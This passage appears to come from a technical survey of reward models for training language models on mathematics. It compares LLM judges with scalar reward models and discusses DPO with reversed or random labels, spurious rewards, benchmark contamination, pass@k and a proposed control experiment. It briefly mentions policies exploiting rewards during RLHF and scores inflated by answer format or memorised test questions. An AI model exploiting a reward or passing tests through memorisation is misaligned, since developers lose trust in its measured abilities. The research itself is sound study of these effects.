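| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | No | 36.0% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, scalar | No | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge, no extra training | No | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, no extra training | No | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained on correctness labels | No | 43.4% |
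| Rule-based checker | Yes | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge, trained on correctness labels | Yes | 43.2% |

The scalar models barely helped, and one lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. Skywork's model had the best public score on RewardBench 2, so a high rank there didn't guarantee a useful reward for mathematics. The trained judge raised accuracy by 8 points without using reference answers. After training on labelled answers, it could judge answers to questions without labels, which is the main reason to train a reward model on correctness.

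The comparison with scalar models isn't entirely fair, because the best judge was four times their size and had trained on this policy's own answers. A fairer comparison would include a 32B scalar model trained on the same 18,774 labels. Size can't explain all of the difference, though, since the 1.7B judge also beat the 7B and 8B scalar models. An 8B Llama judge failed to beat them, scoring 35.7 percent, so writing out an analysis helps only if the judge reasons well enough. Similarly, *Think-RM* (2025) reports that reward models that reason at length outperformed Bradley-Terry reward models and led to better final policies.

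Much of RLLM's lead over RLVR comes from problems on which rules fail to recognise equivalent answers. On 3,000 problems with easily checked answers, RLVR reached 39.6 percent, RLLM with reference answers 40.9, and RLLM without them 41.2. Withholding the right answer from a judge shouldn't improve it, so differences of this size may well be due to chance. The stronger reason to use a judge is that it lets developers train on problems that rules can't mark.

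Training with a weak model as the checker can work worse than training with a rule-based checker. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on another set of problems with complex mathematical answers, giving each checker the reference answers. Average accuracy across their benchmarks rose from 13.3 percent to 16.3 percent with a rule-based checker and to 31.8 percent with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, but fell to 9.5 percent with a 1.5B model trained specifically to compare answers.

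### Whose answers the judge learns from

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained two other versions of the 32B judge with the same method, using answers from different models.

| Answers in the judge's training data | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (no extra training) | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the policy itself | 43.4% |

All three trained judges became more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers they had trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's answers led to a better policy. The differences are small for five competitions, but the pattern fits the earlier advice to label fresh samples from the current policy. It also suggests testing a public reward model on those samples before reusing it.

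The judge also needs to be stronger than the policy. Training the 1.7B model to judge its own answers hardly improved its verdicts, and the resulting policy scored 37.8 percent, compared with 38.8 percent when the judge had no extra training. Developers of the strongest models have no stronger judge to use, so for them the method depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one, or on giving the judge more time, tools or reference answers.

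### Preference rewards where no answer is right

RLVR alone doesn't make a model good at open conversation. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models with a preference reward. Models trained to reason about mathematics scored 10 to 25 points lower than these on chat and creative writing. In the paper's method, the policy writes out its reasoning before it replies, and a Skywork preference model scores only the reply. The training prompts were 7,500 real user requests. The comparison was ordinary RLHF with the same reward model and no written reasoning. In each table cell, the first number is for ordinary RLHF and the second for RLHF with reasoning.

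| Starting model | Chat | MMLU-Redux | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 / 44.0 | 71.7 / 70.0 | 31.8 / 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 / 39.2 | 73.1 / 71.5 | 21.9 / 22.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 / 35.4 | 61.2 / 61.7 | 24.5 / 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 / 34.7 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 24.4 / 22.8 |

Reasoning raised chat scores by 3 to 8 points, but its effect on knowledge scores was mixed. Scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, fell in three of the four comparisons. PopQA scores rose in three, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 36.4 before any of this training and 34.0 after it. A preference reward can teach a model to use its reasoning to write replies that people like without making its factual answers more accurate.

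The order of training stages therefore matters. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon for a 106-billion-parameter model. After supervised training, reinforcement learning on reasoning and code comes first because its rewards are hardest to exploit. RLHF for open-ended quality comes last, so the policy spends the least time training against the reward that is easiest to exploit.

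The last stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. On three tests of answering questions with web search, run just before and after RLHF, two scores barely changed and the third fell from 54.0 to 51.4. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 88.0 percent after the reasoning stage and 88.3 percent at the end of the recipe, so the later stages didn't lower the model's accuracy in mathematics. Chang and colleagues point out that the order of the stages alone can't guarantee this, because every stage changes the same parameters.

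### Choosing the reward

| Training questions | Reward for the policy | Role of a learned reward | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check the answer | The checker's verdict, through RLVR or through repeated rounds of correctness pairs with the likelihood term | Mainly choosing among samples after training, when there is no answer key | Whether selection beats a majority vote; during training, the length of solutions and the probability of correct ones |
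| Only a model can check the answer | Verdicts from a judge that reasons and is stronger than the policy, with reference answers where they exist | Supplies the main reward, after training on correctness labels for the current policy's answers | Accuracy on held-out questions that experts have checked, and the judge's errors on each new round of answers |
| No answer is right or wrong | A preference reward model, late in training and for a limited number of steps | Supplies the main reward, but for quality and not correctness | Scores on mathematics and factual questions before and after the stage |

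## Checking that the correctness labels caused the gain

A policy can score higher after training on correctness labels without having learned anything from them. Training also changes where the policy writes its final answer, how long its reasoning is and which of its existing behaviors it uses most, and any of these changes can raise the score. To measure how much the labels contributed, researchers have to repeat the training with reversed or random labels and compare the results.

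### The same problems with four kinds of pairs

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, made this comparison for preference pairs. They sampled answers to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, and built four training sets from the same problems. In one set, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected answer was incorrect. Another set reversed these labels. In a third, both answers were correct, and in the fourth, both were incorrect. They then trained the larger Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO.

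| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mathematics | Science and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | about 71.1 | – |
| Correct | Incorrect | 73.0 | 57.26 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 71.9 | 57.09 |
| Correct | Correct | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.72 |
| Incorrect | Correct | between 71.9 and 73.0 | 56.63 |

Every set raised the mathematics score, even the reversed one. Ordinary correctness pairs added about 1.9 points and the least useful set about 0.8, so only about 1.1 points depended on which answers went into the pairs and how they were labelled. On science and engineering, the two sets whose rejected answers were incorrect scored about half a point higher than the other two. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning transfers to other subjects better than learning to imitate correct solutions.

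They conclude that much of the training signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. The reversed pairs fit that explanation poorly. Correct solutions presumably contain better reasoning on average, so a policy that learned to prefer the incorrect ones should have got worse. The gain from all four sets suggests that the cause is instead something they share, such as practice with mathematics problems, or chance. Two of the seven mathematics tests have only 30 questions each, so solving one more question in either would raise an equally weighted average of the seven by about half a point.

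The direct evidence for reasoning quality comes from a separate experiment with pairs in which s1-32B wrote the chosen answer and the much smaller s1-3B wrote the rejected one. A judge model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before. Lee and colleagues then trained only on the pairs whose ratings differed most on a given quality. Training on 5,000 of the 16,500 pairs gave accuracy on hard mathematics problems within 0.65 points of the full set's 60 percent. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently across subjects and set sizes. But the selection didn't control for correctness. When the larger model's answer was much more coherent, it was probably also more likely to be the only correct one in the pair, so selecting for coherence may partly have selected for correctness.

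These results come from one policy, which already solved 71 percent of the test problems and had limited room to improve. Correct labels could matter much more for a weaker policy. The experiment also used DPO, so it doesn't show what a reward model would have learned from the four sets.

### Pairs from two weaker models

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, had already shown that preference pairs can help even when nobody has checked the answers. They hypothesize that a policy can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, even if both are worse than what it could write itself. They used DPO to train Tulu-3-8B-SFT to prefer a small model's answers over those of an even smaller model, regardless of whether either answer was correct.

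| Models that wrote the chosen and rejected answers | Their GSM8K accuracy | Policy's GSM8K accuracy | Policy's average on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 76.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 and 39.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 and 44.4 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 and 66.2 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's own preference data | – | 84.2 | 63.0 |

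The clearest case is the smallest Qwen pair, whose chosen answers came from a model almost 10 points worse than the policy on GSM8K, yet the policy gained nearly 4 points. The best pair did as well as Tulu 3's own preference data, for which much stronger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o scored them. The MATH results are less surprising because Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 there, twice the policy's 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 could come just from training on a stronger model's answers.

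Geng and colleagues also tested reversed labels. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of a 3B model, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. With the labels reversed, it fell to 63.2. The contrast was much larger in a simpler experiment on style. A model that initially used 5.9 bold headings per answer used 81.1 after training to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, and 1.1 after training on the reverse. When both answers in each pair had three headings, it used 6.1 after training.

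They prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. A model in this setting is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one:

accuracy = 1 − arccos(α) / π

Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels over another's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. If the first teacher is more accurate, that difference points partly towards the truth, even when both teachers are less accurate than the student. The rest is the teachers' errors, which in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to the student's own errors and do little harm at first.

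For example, a student with α = 0.8 is right 79.5 percent of the time, and teachers with α of 0.5 and 0.2 are right 67 and 56 percent of the time. If their errors are at right angles to one another, a short step along the difference between the teachers raises the student's accuracy to 79.7 percent. A step about twelve times as long lowers it to 71 percent, because the errors added from the teachers outweigh the improvement. The proof therefore explains how two weak teachers can help a stronger student, but it doesn't explain gains as large as those on GSM8K.

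Delta learning also doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant, because a larger model is right more often, so choosing its answer works as a noisy correctness label. If the two smallest Qwen models answered GSM8K questions independently, the chosen answer would be the right one in 75 percent of pairs with exactly one right answer. Random errors in the other 25 percent weaken the training signal but don't reverse it.

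### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the checker's verdict with rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct. One rewarded answers at random, and another rewarded any answer inside `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that marks a final result. A third rewarded answers that matched one of the model's own common wrong answers.

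| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Common wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and some of these models got worse. For Qwen, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. The other rewards changed Qwen's accuracy there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

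Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and those without code 28.0 percent. Training with spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90 percent or more. To test whether the habit caused the gain, they made the original model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. When they trained Qwen on correct answers, its use of code rose and then fell as its reasoning in ordinary language improved, which suggests that it learned something from the true labels that it didn't learn from the random rewards.

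The starting score of 49.4 percent may also have been too low. Critics put the untrained model at 64.3 percent, according to *Spurious Rewards*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper. From that baseline, correct answers add 14.2 points and random rewards add 6.5, so random rewards produce less than half the gain from correct answers, rather than almost three quarters. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same research group, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what good prompting achieves without training.

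Answer format can distort scores in other subjects too. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) rescored the outputs of four 7B models from before and after RLVR on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 points with scoring programs copied from public code, most of which look for a boxed answer first. It fell to 4.0 points with a program that also recognised answers stated in ordinary sentences. Before RLVR, the models had often given the right answer where the first programs didn't look. Lyu attributes 82 percent of the reported gain to format, and an estimate based on language models reading the responses independently was 77 percent. For a 32B model trained with another recipe, almost none of the gain came from format.

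### Why random rewards can raise a score

In *Reasoning or Memorization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the unfinished problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen's figures dropped to 0 and 2 percent.

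Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorised. Performance improved steadily with accurate rewards, didn't improve reliably with random rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found signs of memorisation inside the model. As they trained Qwen with incorrect rewards, it assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but became worse at predicting the full text. They traced the effect to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by scaling particular neurons. But on LiveMathBench, accuracy on the same questions improved slightly under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues attributed to better formatting and skills the model already had.

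Shao and colleagues favour a different explanation, based on clipping, the rule by which GRPO stops reinforcing a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, typically by 20 percent. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 can't reach the upper limit, because that would take its probability above 1. The lower limit still applies, so the token can drift upwards. A token at 0.5 has limits on both sides, at 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but clipping leaves a bias towards what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, Shao and colleagues no longer saw a consistent gain, although results varied widely between runs.

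Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same Qwen model, clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and turning it off often improved the results. They calculate that clipping contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the rest did. They think random rewards help strong models rather than weak ones. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and its accuracy collapsed. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B showed no similar gain, though Shao and colleagues had seen it improve slowly.

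The mathematics behind this view doesn't explain why random rewards would improve a strong model. Chen and colleagues show that if n of G sampled answers are correct, random rewards remove an expected n(G − n)/G from the advantage that true rewards would give the correct answers. The whole advantage is also n(G − n)/G, so random rewards remove all of the useful signal on average, whether the model is strong or weak. With 16 samples, the amount removed is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model should train more steadily. The Llama result doesn't rule out memorisation either, because Chen and colleagues report that both its base model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

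Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. They warn that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

### Random rewards at different stages of training

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) ran random-reward experiments on OLMo 2, whose developers publish checkpoints (saved versions) from throughout its training. The researchers tested the model on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so memorised answers can't explain the gains.

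Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards raised accuracy by more than about half a point on average. Late in pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5 percent, while random rewards added only 4.3. Soon after the developers switched to more carefully selected training data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5 percent.

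The runs behind that average varied widely. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, and the other four contributed almost nothing to the gain. Across twelve checkpoints from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. A single run could therefore have supported almost any conclusion. Reporting the best run would also reintroduce information about correctness, because the researcher needs the right answers to identify that run.

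Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints from just before and just after the switch on identical answers with identical random rewards. On answers generated by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. On answers generated by the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9. Both checkpoints had the same number of correct answers rewarded, so something about the later checkpoint itself caused its larger gains.

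In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with meaningless tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so in the successful runs the model probably learned to use arithmetic skills it already had. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned a more reliable way of writing answers.

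### New ability or more reliable answers

Researchers also disagree about what training on correct answers adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a policy solves a question with probability p, its expected pass@k on that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A test with one easy and one hard question shows how the ranking of two policies can depend on k:

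| Policy | Easy question, p | Hard question, p | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0.05% | 45% | 53% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of open models. Trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 hard GSM8K questions it had solved, and 24 of the questions had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, while training on a stronger model's answers can add new ones.

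Wu and colleagues offer some opposing evidence. After training on random arithmetic with accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the best of 16 samples from the original model, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. However, the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed more than 16 samples to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues for training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems. The OLMo 2 result fits either view, because a model that scores 2.5 percent may still solve many of the problems occasionally.

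Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time and suggest that longer training, or training in which a model acts over many turns, might produce new abilities. For someone who needs one answer, greater reliability improves accuracy whether or not the ability is new. The difference between reliability and new ability matters more when a reward model will choose among many samples. In the example above, a perfect reward model choosing among 128 samples would find a correct answer to 96 percent of problems with the original policy but only 53 percent with the trained one.

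### A control experiment

To check whether correctness labels caused a gain, a developer can train several reward models that differ only in their labels, then train a copy of the same policy against each. The questions, number of pairs and training steps should stay the same, as should the answers where possible.

| Condition | How to build it |
|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer is the chosen one in every pair |
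| Shuffled labels | The same pairs, with the labels swapped in a random half |
| Reversed labels | The same pairs, with every label swapped |
| Style-only pairs | Two correct or two incorrect answers, with the more polished one chosen |
| No training | The original policy with the best prompt found on separate questions |

A reward model trained on shuffled labels gives the same text the same score every time, so its rewards aren't random. It may have learned by chance to reward some feature such as length. Each repeat of this condition therefore needs a new shuffle as well as a new random seed.

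Repeated runs matter most when the expected difference is small. If runs that differ only in their seed vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer needs about 14 runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 1.1 points, the gap Lee and colleagues found. Three or four runs per condition are enough to detect a difference of 3 points. The number of test questions also limits precision. If two policies differ in correctness on 10 percent of 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 2.8 points.

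The developer should run every condition on at least two model families and test the policies on questions written or generated after all the models' training data was collected. The developer can also score the stored outputs with a second program that finds answers in any format, which takes almost no extra work.

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| True labels beat shuffled labels, and reversed labels do worse than shuffled ones | The labels caused at least part of the gain |
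| True and shuffled labels give the same gain | The gain came from some other part of training |
| Reversed labels also beat the untrained policy | Some of the gain doesn't depend on correctness, so only the lead over shuffled labels counts |
| Style-only pairs do as well as true labels | Style may explain the gain, and the pairs need closer matching |
| The gain appears in only one model family | It depends on habits or memories from that family's pretraining |
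| The gain appears only on older tests | The model has probably seen the questions before |
| The gain shrinks with the second scoring program | Part of it was a change in answer format |
| Pass@1 rises but pass@k doesn't | Answers became more reliable, with no sign of new ability |

With five seeds and two model families, the four trained conditions take 40 policy runs. A developer with a smaller budget can keep only the true and shuffled labels and use three seeds, which takes 12 runs. If the pairs already match in style, a clear lead of true labels over shuffled labels in both families is much stronger evidence that the correctness labels caused the gain than any improvement over the untrained policy.
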